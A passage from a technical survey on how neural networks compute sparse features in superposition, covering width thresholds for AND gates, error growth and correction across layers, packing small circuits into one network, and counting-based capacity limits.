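In the limit where ln m is much larger than ln k, changing the criterion halves the required width and changing the bias divides it by four. The effects are smaller in the example, where ln m is only 4.6 times ln k. Changing the criterion makes a difference of only 12 per cent at a bias of 3/2 and 7 per cent at the best bias, while changing the bias saves about a third. The limiting formula, 2k ln m, would give 553 dimensions for the example instead of 3,175. It comes within 10 per cent of the full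 formula only when m is at least about the 3,100th power of k. At the opposite extreme, where ln m and ln k are nearly equal, all four thresholds are 32k ln k.

A width of 4,096 lies between the thresholds for biases of 1.5 and 1.61. At this width, with 20 active features, raising the bias from the lower value to the higher increases the share of inputs without any error from roughly 76 to 98 per cent.

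This adjustment requires knowing k. Li and colleagues give the rule θ = 3/2 + ½√(k/d)(q₀ − q₁), where q₁ is the level that one of k standard normal variables exceeds on average, and q₀ is the corresponding level for m − k variables. They also prove that no other weights and bias shared by all gates lower the last threshold, even if chosen using the readouts of the particular input. It is an open question whether adapting each gate's weights to its own feature directions could do better. For the average count, they prove that such adaptation does not help to leading order.

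Computing the ANDs directly also takes more width than detecting the features first. With the best bias, detecting every feature correctly takes a width of k(λ₁ + λ₀)², or 1,187 in the example, and exact logic could then compute the ANDs. Direct computation needs more width because its bias must separate the sum of the two lowest active readouts from the sum of the highest active readout and the highest absent one.

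### How sharp the thresholds are at finite size

A threshold proved in a limit does not give the failure rate of a particular layer. The estimate √(2 ln n) for the largest of n normal variables is too high for small n. For 20 variables it gives 2.45, while the level that one of them exceeds on average is 1.64. Replacing λ₁ and λ₀ with these more accurate levels lowers the no-error threshold in the example from 4,748 to about 3,275 dimensions with a bias of 3/2, and from 3,175 to about 1,877 with the adjusted bias. At these lower widths, which Li and colleagues call the centres of the transition, the limiting theory predicts no errors on about 30 per cent of inputs with a bias of 3/2 and 15 per cent with the adjusted bias. At 4,748 dimensions with a bias of 3/2, the exact distribution gives no errors on about 93 per cent of inputs.

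The exact distribution also allows very large layers to be simulated without constructing any feature directions. Each draw requires only H, the readouts of the k active features and the few most extreme readouts of absent features. Li and colleagues ran 4,096 draws per setting, with k = 64, 256 and 1,024. Most settings used m = k⁴ features, which is about a trillion for k = 1,024.

At k = 1,024 and a width of about 369,000, which is 1.35 times the centre for the adjusted bias, the layer with that bias made no error on 3,984 of the 4,096 draws. With a bias of 3/2, it succeeded on only two of the same draws. Choosing the bias separately for each draw, after seeing the readouts, reduced the width needed for a success rate of one half by only 2 to 7 per cent compared with the fixed rule.

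High reliability requires a width well above the centre. For 99 per cent success with a trillion features and 1,024 active, the limiting theory gives a width of 1.54 times the centre with the adjusted bias and 2.08 times the same centre with a bias of 3/2. In all 77 simulated settings for pairwise ANDs above the centre, the predicted success rate was either below the observed rate or within the observed rate's statistical error, so the theory tended to overestimate the width needed.

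The two criteria also gave different results, but the gap was modest until the number of features became unrealistically large. With a bias of 3/2 and 1.2 times the corresponding centre, 96 per cent of draws had no error, while the exact average was 2.3 errors per draw. With m = k⁶⁴, more features than any network could hold, a layer at 1.5 times the centre made no error on any of the 4,096 draws. Its average was still 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors per draw, all from inputs too rare to have appeared in the sample.

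For the same reason, a sample can badly underestimate the average. In the setting with 3,984 successes, an estimate from the draws was 0.063 errors with a standard error of 0.011, but the exact value was 0.327. The standard error was also misleading, because the sample lacked the draws that would have revealed the spread.

These simulations test how quickly the limiting formulas become accurate. They sample from the model's own distribution, so they provide no evidence that the model describes trained networks. Li and colleagues also checked the shortcut against layers with explicitly constructed random directions, using 30 or 40 features with 8 active, and the distributions agreed.

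### A tiny error rate can hide frequent failure

A layer is usually scored by the fraction of its outputs that are wrong. For pairwise ANDs this fraction is nearly uninformative, because almost all pairs contain no active feature, and their gates have the largest margin. Li and colleagues prove that for a fixed type of gate, weights and bias, the expected fraction tends to zero whenever d/k grows without bound, regardless of the number of features, so no factor of log m is needed.

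One example is a layer with 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, whose width is at the centre for the adjusted bias. Its expected fraction of wrong outputs is 7.1 × 10⁻²², but it makes at least one error on 85 per cent of inputs and averages 427 errors per input. At 0.6 times that width, the expected fraction is still 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁸, but all 4,096 draws contained errors. In the smaller layer, which has width 4,096, a bias of 3/2 gives a wrong output on about one input in four, although the expected error rate is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

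Training losses and benchmark scores often average over outputs in this way. The average error can be low even when a layer fails on most inputs, so a claim that a layer computes all these ANDs has to specify which kind of error it excludes.

### What the model assumes

The thresholds apply when the active set is chosen independently of the feature directions. If an adversary chooses the set after seeing the directions, the required width is again of order k² log m, at least when the bias is 3/2 and ln k is small compared with ln m. The model also leaves out the systematic interference from features that have similar directions and are often active together.

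The assumption of normal coordinates matters more for the probability of no error than for the average number of errors. For a bias of 3/2, Li and colleagues prove that the leading exponent of a single gate's error probability is the same for a wide range of other independent coordinates, such as random signs, so the width sufficient for a small average number of errors carries over to them. The result for the probability of no error relies on the exact joint distribution of the readouts, and nobody has shown that it holds for other random directions, let alone correlated or learned ones.

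The basic model also assumes that the layer stores only the k features being read. Li and colleagues extend it to layers that also carry v² active features from an independent set of random directions, which multiplies every threshold by 1 + v²/k. For example, if the gates read only a quarter of the active features, the required width quadruples. The logarithms still depend only on the features the gates read.

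Finally, the gates form a single layer. A second layer would receive outputs whose errors are already correlated, because one extreme readout in the first layer can change many outputs at once. Li and colleagues have no sharp threshold for that case, and their bound for circuits with several layers goes back to adding up the failure probabilities of individual gates.

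## Carrying a computation through many layers

The bounds for a single layer limit the error when the input is clean or has a known amount of noise. In a deep network, each layer receives the errors of the layer before it and can pass them on, amplify them or remove them, so an error that is harmless after one layer may exceed the signal after three.

Computing everything in a single layer avoids passing errors from one layer to the next. After L layers of two-input logic gates, each output depends on at most 2^L inputs, and Hänni and colleagues write it as a linear combination of ANDs of up to 2^L features. One wide layer can represent all of these ANDs, but its error falls very slowly with width when the ANDs have many inputs. For a circuit three gates deep, the ANDs have up to eight inputs, and halving the error takes 256 times as many neurons. Using several layers needs far fewer neurons,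 provided the errors stay small.

### How errors grow

Let eₗ be the typical readout error after layer l. A simple model of the next layer is

eₗ₊₁² = g²eₗ² + η²,

where η is the new interference that the layer adds and g, the gain, is the factor by which it changes the size of an existing error. The squares appear because the variances of independent errors add.

Suppose each layer adds an error of size η = 0.05. With a gain of 1, the error after 100 layers is 0.5 if the added errors partly cancel, or 5 if they all point in the same direction. With partial cancellation, the error levels off at about 0.11 for a gain of 0.9 and reaches about 1,500 after 100 layers for a gain of 1.1.

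The gain is well above 1 for features in superposition, unless something removes the errors. If a layer reads every feature and writes the estimates back along new random directions, it also writes back the small nonzero readouts of the absent features. Almost all m features are absent, and each has an error of about eₗ. Since two random directions overlap by about 1/√d, these errors together shift each new readout by about eₗ√(m/d). For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, √(m/d) is 15.6. With 10 active features, the readout error grows from 0.05 to 0.77 after one rewriting and 12 after two.

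All the absent features contribute to this feedback, so sparsity does not limit it. A layer could avoid the feedback by passing its activations on unchanged, but it has to read features and write results to compute anything.

Suppose a correcting step replaces every estimate below 1/3 with 0 and every estimate above 2/3 with 1. As long as all errors are below 1/3, the gain in the recursion is zero and the error resets to η at each layer, so in the example it would stay at 0.05 at any depth. However, the obvious implementation needs separate neurons for each of the million features, and the layer has only 4,096.

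### Rounding sums of features

Hänni and colleagues correct m features with fewer than m units by rounding sums of features instead of individual ones. Each unit connects at random to a fraction 1/√(dk) of the features, and each connection has a random sign. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions with 10 active, each feature connects to about 20 units and each unit to about 4,900 features. The layer then works as follows:

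1. A linear readout estimates every feature from the activations.
2. Each unit adds up the estimates of its own features, with their signs.
3. Each unit rounds its sum to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

The first two steps are linear and combine into one matrix, so the whole procedure takes one layer. The rounding function is a staircase, flat within 1/3 of each whole number, and takes eight ReLUs. For example, suppose a unit has one active feature, with a positive sign and an estimate of 1.1, and the errors of its absent features add up to 0.12. The sum of 1.22 rounds to 1, the same result that error-free estimates would have given.

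If every unit rounds correctly, the output is the vector that error-free features would have produced. This vector is again a superposition, in which each feature's new direction has entries of equal size and random sign on that feature's units. Active features that share units still interfere with one another's readouts, but this interference is of order √(k/d), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the size of the input error.

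Rounding can fail if three or more active features share a unit and have the same sign, because their sum exceeds 2 and the staircase cuts it off. With 4,096 units and 10 active features, an average of only about 0.06 units per input have three or more active features, regardless of sign. Hänni and colleagues assume that k is at most of order d^(1/3), which keeps such collisions rare.

Noise in the estimates is the greater danger. Each unit adds the errors of m/√(dk) estimates with random signs. If each error is about √(k/d), their sum has a standard deviation of

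√m · k^(1/4) / d^(3/4),

which must be well below 1/3. The quantity that must be small is therefore m√k/d^(3/2). For a fixed k, a layer can correct a number of features of order d^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors.

At realistic sizes this condition is hard to meet. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions with 10 active, the standard deviation is 3.5, about ten times the margin. Under the normal approximation, the layer needs about 950,000 units for all of them to round correctly on 99 per cent of inputs. That is almost one unit per feature, and each unit consists of eight ReLUs. If one per cent of the units may round incorrectly, the layer still needs about 330,000. The advantage of superposition appears only at larger sizes. For a billion features, the layer needs about 110 million units, or one for every nine features, for all of them to round correctly.

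### The theorem for deep circuits

Hänni and colleagues use this layer to emulate Boolean circuits. Each circuit layer has m gates, and each gate computes a 0 or 1 from at most two values in the previous layer. At most k values in any layer are 1. The network alternates between layers that compute ANDs and layers that correct errors. ANDs are enough because any two-input gate is a linear combination of its inputs, their AND and a constant. For example, the OR of zₐ and z_b is zₐ + z_b minus their AND.

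Up to logarithmic factors, an AND layer leaves an error of order k/√d, and the correction layer reduces it to √(k/d). By the theorem, a network with 2L layers and a width of order m^(2/3)k², again up to logarithmic factors, can emulate a circuit of width m with L layers, where L may be as large as any fixed power of m. For a fixed k, a network of width d can emulate circuits of width about d^(3/2), which have more gates per layer than the network has neurons per layer.

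The required width does not grow as any power of the depth L, because each correction removes the earlier error. The probability of failure adds up across layers, but Hänni and colleagues make it smaller than any power of 1/m in each layer, so the total is still negligible. This argument works because each layer's random weights are independent of the errors that reach that layer.

The theorem allows the network to fail on a negligible fraction of the inputs for which the circuit is sparse. If k stays fixed as m grows, a union bound over the inputs again shows that some choice of weights works for all of them. If k grows as a power of m, there are too many inputs for the union bound. The result is then a fixed-input guarantee, and someone who knows the weights might be able to find an input that fails.

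Requiring sparsity in every layer of the circuit also excludes some simple computations. A NOT gate turns a feature that is usually absent into one that is usually present. A layer with many NOT gates would therefore have more than k active values on most inputs.

Hänni and colleagues' proof of the deep-circuit theorem is incomplete. They sketch in a few sentences how to combine the AND layer and the correction layer, without tracking the constants and logarithms from one to the next. Their more detailed proof for the correction layer breaks off mid-sentence near the end, although they state the bounds that should follow. For the AND layer, they need to split an arbitrary list of pairs into a few balanced groups, and they assert without argument that this is possible. These gaps look repairable. For the correction layer, the calculation above even allows an input error larger by a factor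 of √k than their theorem does. But they have only a plausible outline of a proof for the exponent 3/2 for deep circuits, whereas the single-layer bounds for linear readouts have full proofs.

### Many small networks in one

Rounding also requires features that take only a few separate values. A feature that records an angle or a brightness varies continuously, so it has no nearest allowed value to round to. A scheme from 2024 is meant to cover such cases by compressing many small neural networks, called circuits, into one large network. The circuits can compute any function, but only a few can be active on a given input. Below, m is the number of circuits, k the number active at once, w the width of each circuit and d the width of the large network.

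In the original version, each circuit uses its own random projection to read from and write to the large network's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each neuron in a circuit has about log d copies in the large network, and averaging them reduces the damage when another circuit uses one of them. The designers assumed that each circuit tolerates a small amount of noise. They estimated the interference in one layer at about (w/d)√(km), up to logarithmic factors and the size of the circuits' weights and activations. From this they concluded that the large network needs about k times as many parameters as all the circuits combined, again up to logarithmic factors.

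The estimate for one layer was correct, but the conclusion for many layers did not follow. The argument assumed at each layer that the error inherited from the previous layer was small. The designers bounded the interference that each layer adds, but they did not calculate how the next layer's weights change the inherited error. In the original scheme, that error grows too quickly. The designers later acknowledged the mistake and pointed to a repaired version, published in June 2025.

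### How noise returns in the second layer

The repaired scheme has no residual stream. It divides each layer of the large network into w groups of d/w neurons and places s copies of each circuit neuron within one group. Two circuits never share more than one neuron in a group, and the assignment changes from layer to layer so that a circuit does not keep overlapping with the same circuits.

The errors arise in two stages. The network can place its inputs so that the first layer computes every active circuit without interference from the inactive ones. But an active circuit switches on neurons that it shares with inactive circuits. If an inactive circuit shares one of these neurons, one of its s copies holds a false value, which shifts the circuit's average over the copies by 1/s of that value. This happens with probability about s²w/d, so the mean squared leak is w/d, regardless of s. With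 k active circuits, the typical error in an inactive circuit is √(kw/d).

In the second layer, these false values return to the active circuits. The large network's weight matrix contains the weights of all m circuits, including the inactive ones. The inactive circuits' weights process the false values and write the results to those circuits' neurons, some of which also belong to active circuits. Each inactive circuit adds only a little noise, but there are almost m of them, so the total variance is m · (w/d) · (kw/d), which gives an error of (w/d)√(km).

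Without further protection, the error would grow by a factor of about √(mw/d) per layer. This is the same gain as in the recursion above, because mw is the number of stored neurons. The scheme prevents this growth by using the flat part of the ReLU. An inactive circuit's neurons have inputs below zero, and weak noise does not push those inputs above zero, so a neuron that serves only inactive circuits outputs exactly zero. Noise can pass only through the few neurons that active circuits use.

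The inactive circuits' errors therefore stay the same size, while the active circuits' errors accumulate. The table gives the leading term of each error, without constants.

| Layer | Error in inactive circuits | Error in active circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(kw/d) | √((k − 1)w/d) |
| 2 | √(kw/d) | (w/d)√(km) |
| l, from 2 on | √(kw/d) | (w/d)√((l − 1)km) |

For typical errors, the quantity that must be small is kmw²/d², multiplied by the depth. To estimate the worst case, the designers treat the errors as normal and take the largest over all of the roughly mᵏ possible inputs. This adds a factor of about √(k log m) and gives a worst-case error of order (kw/d)√(m log m). The number of circuits can then be at most about

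d² / (k²w²),

up to logarithmic factors. The number of copies s must also be well above k, because an inactive circuit that shares a neuron with every active one has an error of up to k/s.

By this estimate, the circuits cannot have more parameters in total than the large network, since each circuit has about w² weights per layer and the large network has d². The network can store the activations of far more circuits than it can compute. For a network of width 1,000 and circuits of width 4, with one circuit active, the designers' formula for storage gives about nine trillion circuits, while the formula for computation gives 62,500, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

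Unlike the tail bound for a single readout, these error terms are not proved bounds. The calculation assumes that different circuits' contributions are uncorrelated. The worst-case term also treats the errors on different inputs as independent, although the same pairs of circuits share neurons on every input. The designers acknowledge this dependence and argue that its effect is small when k is much smaller than m. All the terms also assume that the noise never switches on a neuron that should be off.

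That last assumption needs a stricter condition than the table suggests. The table describes the average over s copies, but the ReLU acts on each copy before the averaging. Each neuron is used by about msw/d circuits, so the variance of its noise is about s · kmw²/d², which is s times the variance of the average. This also explains most of the difference between the limit of d² here and the d^(3/2) of Hänni and colleagues. They connect each feature to √(d/k) units, and setting s = √(d/k) and w = 1 turns the variance into m√k/d^(3/2), the quantity that had to be small for rounding. Using fewer copies reduces the noise on each neuron but increases the error when two circuits collide.

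Alex Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) describes a construction with zero error when exactly one circuit is active on each input. It divides the layer into blocks of memory and alternates between reading from one block and writing to another, like ping-pong buffers in programming. The construction does not directly extend to inputs that activate several circuits.

Since the largest error first appears in the second layer, experiments with a single computing layer can miss it. This may matter for Newgas's result that small trained networks connect every neuron to every feature, because those networks had only one such layer. One of the designers of the repaired scheme trained similar toy models and also found no sparse connections. When she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network, each circuit connected to only a few neurons. She describes this evidence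 as very preliminary.

### Simulated rotations

In December 2025, the designers tested the repaired scheme on a network whose weights they set by hand. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed random angle, once per layer for five layers, but only if a switch is on. The switch, α, should be 0 or 1. Two of the circuit's four neurons store the vector and the other two store the switch.

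The switch needs two neurons so that it can correct its own errors. A single neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) would map 1 to 1 and 0 to 0, but it would double any small error in a switch that is on. An error of 0.01 would grow to 0.32 after five layers. The circuits instead compute

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5),

which is 0 for any α below 0.25 and 1 for any α above 0.75. The rotating vector has no such protection because every angle is allowed, so its errors accumulate while the circuit is active.

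The scheme required the weights of different circuits to be uncorrelated, but all the rotation circuits use the same weights for their switches, so the designers had to change the scheme before it worked. The modified version stores the average weights separately and balances them so that their interference averages to zero. It also requires that active circuits do not amplify their own errors, a condition missing from the original assumptions.

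The main test used a network of width 1,000 with 557 circuits and six copies of each circuit neuron. Without superposition, the network could hold 250 circuits. The researchers ran the network once with each circuit active alone, then 55,700 times with random pairs active and 55,700 times with random triples. They compared the error in the rotated vector with 1, the vector's length, which is the error from always guessing the average vector, zero.

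| Active circuits | Rotations for which the average circuit beat guessing | Rotations for which every circuit beat guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The error formula was accurate for the first layer with one active circuit, but its predictions became too low as the errors grew. With one active circuit, it predicts a mean squared error of about 0.03 at the fifth rotation, but the error in the simulation had reached at least 1 by then. A second active circuit raises the predicted mean squared error at the second rotation from 0.008 to 0.14, mostly because the switch weights shared by all the circuits produce large values.

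The designers attribute the failure to noise that switches on neurons meant to stay off. Those neurons let through more noise, which switches on still more neurons, a cascade the designers call a seizure. It seems to start in the switches of inactive circuits, and a rough calculation for this network suggests why. Each neuron serves about 13 circuits, and with one active circuit the noise on a switch neuron has a standard deviation of about 0.45 in the second layer. In an inactive circuit, half of the switch neurons turn on if their noise exceeds 0.5, and under the normal approximation about one in eight of them do. The other half turn on only if their noise exceeds 1.5, which almost never happens. The failure occurs even though kmw²/d², the quantity that was supposed to be small, is only 0.009.

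One of the designers says the scheme works when mw²/d² is below about 0.004. For a network of width d = 1,000 and circuits of width w = 4, that allows m = 250 circuits, the same number that fit without superposition. If the same limit holds at a width of 4,096, the network could run about 4,200 circuits, roughly four times as many as fit without superposition. The designers think extra layers for error correction could keep the computation stable for longer. These layers could repair the switches, but could repair the rotating vectors only if the circuits used a limited set of angles. Even then, the designers expect it would be very difficult to fit in many more independent circuits.

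## Limits on how many features can be computed

Each construction so far shows that some width is enough, but not whether a much smaller width would also work. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first limits that don't depend on a particular construction. A network with d neurons in each layer can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features, although the number of features a vector of length d can store grows exponentially with d. The limit applies to designs that can handle every task in a large family, using a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight.

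### Why storage is cheap

Suppose at most two features are active at once. If every pair of feature directions has an inner product below 1/4 in magnitude, the readout is below 1/2 for absent features and above 3/4 for active ones, so a threshold between those values separates them on every input. The tail bound for a single overlap and a union bound over pairs together show that about 6 × 10²⁶ random directions in 4,096 dimensions meet this condition with 99 per cent probability.

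The activations can store this many features because they only have to identify one input at a time. Picking two features out of 6 × 10²⁶ takes 177 bits, which 4,096 numbers can easily hold. Those 4,096 numbers don't include the feature directions, which take another 4,096 numbers per feature. A network that computes features has to hold its rule for all inputs in its weights, so the limit on computation comes from counting the weights.

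### Counting the tasks

In Adler and Shavit's setting, the inputs are m binary features, at most k = 2 of which are active, and the network computes an ordered list of m′ outputs. The layers, activation functions, and input and output codes must be the same for every task in a family, and only the weights may change.

The simplest family of tasks consists of the m! ways to rearrange m features. Three features have six rearrangements, but two bits of weights allow only four different networks, so at least two rearrangements have no network that computes them. In general, a family of N tasks requires about log₂ N bits of weights, and fewer than one task in a thousand can be computed with weights more than ten bits shorter than log₂ N. For rearrangements, log₂(m!) is about m(log₂ m − 1.44), or 18.5 million bits for a million features.

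The same count applies to pairwise ANDs. For any fixed set of m′ pairs of features, outputting their ANDs in a different order is a different task, so there are at least m′! tasks, and the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. The argument does not depend on how the network computes, so it covers every activation function and pattern of connections.

If the network may be wrong on some inputs, two tasks that differ on only a few inputs can share the same weights. Adler and Shavit therefore count only tasks that are far apart. Suppose the network errs on at most a fraction ε of the inputs, and any two tasks in a collection differ on more than a fraction 2ε. The network's outputs then match the right task on more inputs than any other task in the collection, so each task needs its own weights. To build such a collection of rearrangements, they pick one, discard all those too close to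 it, and repeat. The collection contains at least ((1 − 2ε)m)! rearrangements. For a million features and ε = 0.1, the number of bits required falls only from 18.5 million to 14.5 million.

The bound for ANDs uses errors measured only on inputs that activate one of the listed pairs. Without this restriction, the bound would fail. For example, with a million features and a million listed pairs, a network that always outputs zeros is right on 99.9998 per cent of the inputs with two active features.

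### From bits to neurons

A layer that maps d neurons to d neurons has d² weights, so L such layers with b bits per weight hold Lbd² bits. This total must be at least about m′ log₂ m′ for different tasks to have different weights. For fixed L and b, the width d must therefore be at least of order √(m′ log m′). The number of outputs m′ is then at most of order d²/log d, since log m′ is at least log d whenever the outputs outnumber the neurons.

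One layer of width 4,096 with 8 bits per weight can compute at most about 6.3 million features, compared with a limit of 6 × 10²⁶ for storing them. The 6.3 million figure assumes that the layer only has to be able to compute one fixed list of pairs, in any order. If it must be able to compute any list of pairs among a million features, each output takes about 39 bits and the limit falls to 3.5 million. Adler and Shavit point out that the bound also restricts model compression. For example, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 roughly halves the maximum number of features the layer can compute.

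### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that computes any list of m′ pairwise ANDs with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, which exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of √(log m′).

Each feature has its own random set of s neurons, with s of order log m, and adds 1 to each of them when it is active. The network reads a feature by averaging over that feature's s neurons. The reading is at least 1 for an active feature and 1/s for an inactive feature that shares one neuron with an active one. The network then writes each reading onto the neurons of the feature's new position. Reading and writing are both linear, so they combine into a single d-by-d matrix.

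A neuron that should be 0 now receives many small positive amounts. It adds up the readings of about ms/d features. Each absent feature shares a neuron with an active one with probability about ks²/d, and its reading is then 1/s. The expected total is

kms²/d².

With k = 2 and s of order log m, this stays small once d is a large enough multiple of √m log m.

If every value that should be 0 is below 1/4 and every value that should be 1 is above 3/4, two ReLU steps restore them exactly. The network computes y = ReLU(x − 1/4) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). Any number of such layers can therefore follow one another without accumulating error. A random choice of neurons could still fail on some inputs, but the designer can test every pair of active features and redraw the neurons if any pair fails. The finished network is then correct on every allowed input.

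The scheme saves neurons only in wide layers. Suppose two features are active, each feature uses 12 to 16 neurons, every neuron rounds at 1/2, and the chance overlaps are independent. Rearranging a million features without error on 99 per cent of inputs then takes about 130,000 neurons, whereas the counting bound, with one bit per weight, would allow as few as about 4,300. A layer of width 4,096 could rearrange only about 1,800 features, fewer than it has neurons. The number of features matches the number of neurons at a width of roughly 11,000.

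### Sorting the inputs

To compute pairwise ANDs, the network assigns each output its own random set of order log m′ neurons. Both of the output's inputs write to that set, and each neuron subtracts 1 before its ReLU, so the whole set turns on only if both inputs are active. The network then averages over each output's set, writes the results onto a new random code and thresholds again.

Inputs that affect many outputs make this harder. An input that affects t outputs writes to about t log m′ neurons, so two active inputs of this kind meet by chance on about t² log² m′/d neurons. At the construction's width and t = m′^(1/4), that comes to about log m′ neurons, as many as one output uses. A larger t would produce more noise than the thresholds can remove. Adler and Shavit therefore call an input light if it affects at most m′^(1/4) outputs and heavy otherwise. With a million outputs, a heavy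 input affects at least 32. They then give separate neurons to three groups of outputs:

- For outputs with two light inputs, the network uses the output sets just described.
- For outputs with two heavy inputs, each input has its own random set, containing a fraction m′^(−1/4) of the neurons. Two inputs share about log m′ neurons by chance, and those neurons compute their AND, as in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. This works because there are at most 2m′^(3/4) heavy inputs.
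- For outputs with one heavy and one light input, the heavy input has its own random set, and the light input writes to random parts of the sets of its heavy partners.

In the mixed group, an input that affects more than √m′ outputs would make too many light inputs share the same neurons. Adler and Shavit let each of these very heavy inputs write to a constant fraction of the neurons. If two of them were active together, they would switch on a large part of the layer, so an extra neuron detects this case and forces all the group's outputs to zero. The neurons for pairs of heavy inputs still compute the AND of each pair.

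### More than two active features

The detecting neuron relies on k = 2, because if two very heavy inputs and a light one are active, it also erases the correct ANDs between the light input and the heavy ones. For larger k, Adler and Shavit build many copies of the network, arranged in pairs, and randomly assign every feature to one copy in each pair. In any given pair, two particular active features are assigned to the same copy, without the other k − 2, with probability 1/2^(k−1). Another mechanism silences any copy with more than two active features, and the network combines the outputs of the rest. Handling every set of active features takes on the order of k2ᵏ log m copies.

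For a million features and k = 3, a union bound gives 142 pairs of copies. Each copy computes only about a quarter of the outputs, but with a million outputs and no constant factor in the width formula, the copies together contain about 1.8 million neurons, more than one per output. For k = 10, the bound gives about 65,000 pairs. Adler and Shavit note that most other parts of the construction work for any fixed k, so tasks without very heavy inputs may not need the copies. The lower bounds hold for k = 2, so they also apply to any network that handles more active features.

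Some restriction on the number of active features is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit credit Ryan Williams with observing that, if the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture is true, a single layer with far fewer than m′/log m′ neurons cannot compute m′ pairwise ANDs on all inputs, however many features are active. The conjecture concerns how quickly an algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection.

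### Comparing the published rates

The table gives the number of features, or of small networks, that a width of d can handle, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Task | Number at width d | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Storing features | exponential in d | fixed k and fixed error |
| Making every pairwise AND readable (Hänni and colleagues) | any fixed power of d | one fixed task, with a separate readout for each AND |
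| Computing any list of pairwise ANDs (Adler and Shavit) | d², which is also the upper limit | fixed k, fixed depth and precision, thresholds between stages |
| Running deep circuits (Hänni and colleagues) | d^(3/2) | fixed k, linear readouts with error of order √(k/d) |
| Running many small networks of width w | d²/(k²w²) | an estimate rather than a proof |

A random layer can make more pairwise ANDs readable than the upper limit allows a layer of the same size to output in any required order. A million features have 5 × 10¹¹ pairwise ANDs, and with 10 features active, a random layer of about 170,000 neurons makes them all readable on a typical input. A square layer with one bit per weight would need at least 4.3 million neurons to output that many ANDs in any required order.

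The two results are compatible because computing every AND is a single task. If the order of the outputs does not matter, the number of tasks is the number of ways to choose m′ pairs from all m(m − 1)/2, and there is only one way to choose them all. The layer's weights therefore don't have to encode any information about the task and can be random. The readouts determine the order of the outputs. They consist of 5 × 10¹¹ vectors with 170,000 entries each, or about 8.5 × 10¹⁶ entries in total, which is far more than enough to hold the 1.9 × 10¹³ bits the counting argument requires. The bound on parameters still holds, but it no longer limits the number of neurons, because the readout matrix is not square.

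A later layer of width d is too narrow for all these readouts. If it must be able to select any list of ANDs, it can use at most order d²/log d of them. Li and colleagues also give each gate its own readout unit, so their widths of order k log m measure a different resource from the widths in Adler and Shavit's bounds.

The difference between d² and d^(3/2) has another cause, the accuracy of what one layer passes to the next. When k features are active at random, linear readouts that give 1 on their own features have a root-mean-square error of at least about √(k/d), by the rank argument behind the Welch bound.

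A threshold can completely remove an error of this size. With d = 4,096, m = d² (16.8 million) and 20 active features, every linear readout scaled in this way has a root-mean-square error of at least 0.07. Yet with random directions, a threshold at 1/2 identifies every feature correctly on all but about one input in 100,000.

The required accuracy determines how many neurons each feature needs. As in the scheme for many small networks, using fewer neurons per feature reduces the noise on each neuron, but each shared neuron then causes a larger error. Hänni and colleagues need about √(d/k) neurons per feature to keep every readout error close to √(k/d). Adler and Shavit only need each value to fall on the correct side of a threshold, so order log m neurons per feature are enough. This allows m to reach order d², up to logarithmic factors.

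The rate d^(3/2) is therefore the rate one construction achieves with accurate linear readouts, not a limit on circuits in general. That construction also works better when many features are active, because its width grows as k² instead of 2ᵏ.

### Cases outside the limits

The factor log m′ in the lower bound depends on a fixed order of outputs. If the next layer can adapt to any order, rearranging the features takes no extra bits. An unordered list of a million ANDs of pairs among a million features still takes 20.4 million bits, compared with 38.9 million for an ordered list. Adler and Shavit prove a lower bound of order m′ bits when the network may err on up to an eighth of the test inputs and the list contains at most half of all pairs. This bound limits capacity to order d² instead of d²/log d.

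Precision and depth matter because the counting argument limits only the total number of bits. A single weight with unlimited digits could specify any task, so without a limit on precision the argument gives no bound on the number of neurons. Shi and colleagues' construction does not exploit this, since it needs only a constant number of bits per weight on average. Extra layers also add bits, so with 100 layers of width 4,096 and 8 bits per weight, the limit rises from 6.3 million features to about 490 million. Shi and colleagues therefore state the separation between storing and computing only for networks of fixed depth that can compute every task in a specified family.

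The bounds also do not apply to a network built for one particular function. For example, a short description is enough to specify a rearrangement that moves each of a million features one position along. A trained language model also computes a single function, but Adler and Shavit reply that its architecture must be able to compute many different functions before training selects one. They sketch how a bound might follow. If training on many different shuffles of a text of r words produced functions that differ on enough inputs, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits. They do not attempt a proof, and a model might learn nearly the same function from two different shuffles.

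## Checking a bound on given weights

The constructions choose their feature directions at random, and the capacity limits apply to whole families of networks. A researcher studying one trained network has a single matrix of feature directions, which usually comes from a sparse autoencoder and follows no known distribution. The guarantees a theorem can give for this matrix depend on the researcher's assumptions about the inputs.

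### The worst input for one readout

Suppose that at most k features are active and that their values lie between −1 and 1. The worst interference on feature i is then exactly the sum of the k largest values of |cᵢⱼ| over the other features, where cᵢⱼ = rᵢ·aⱼ. No k terms can add up to more, and an input reaches this sum by activating those k features with values of 1 or −1 that match the signs of cᵢⱼ.

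For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 50 largest overlaps in a feature's row average 4.28 standard deviations, or 0.067, so the worst interference with 50 active features is about 3.3. This total varies little between features, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If feature values cannot be negative, only overlaps of the same sign add up, which gives the slightly lower 3.2 calculated earlier. For a typical feature, the row sum stays below 1/2 with up to six active features, while the coherence bound kμ stays below 1/2 only with up to four.

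The calculation takes little compute. Each row requires m inner products of length d, about 4 billion multiplications, and finding the k largest entries takes time proportional to m. All million rows require about 4 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, which take 40 seconds on hardware that performs 10¹⁴ per second. Each row can be discarded once its sum is known, so there is no need to store all 10¹² entries.

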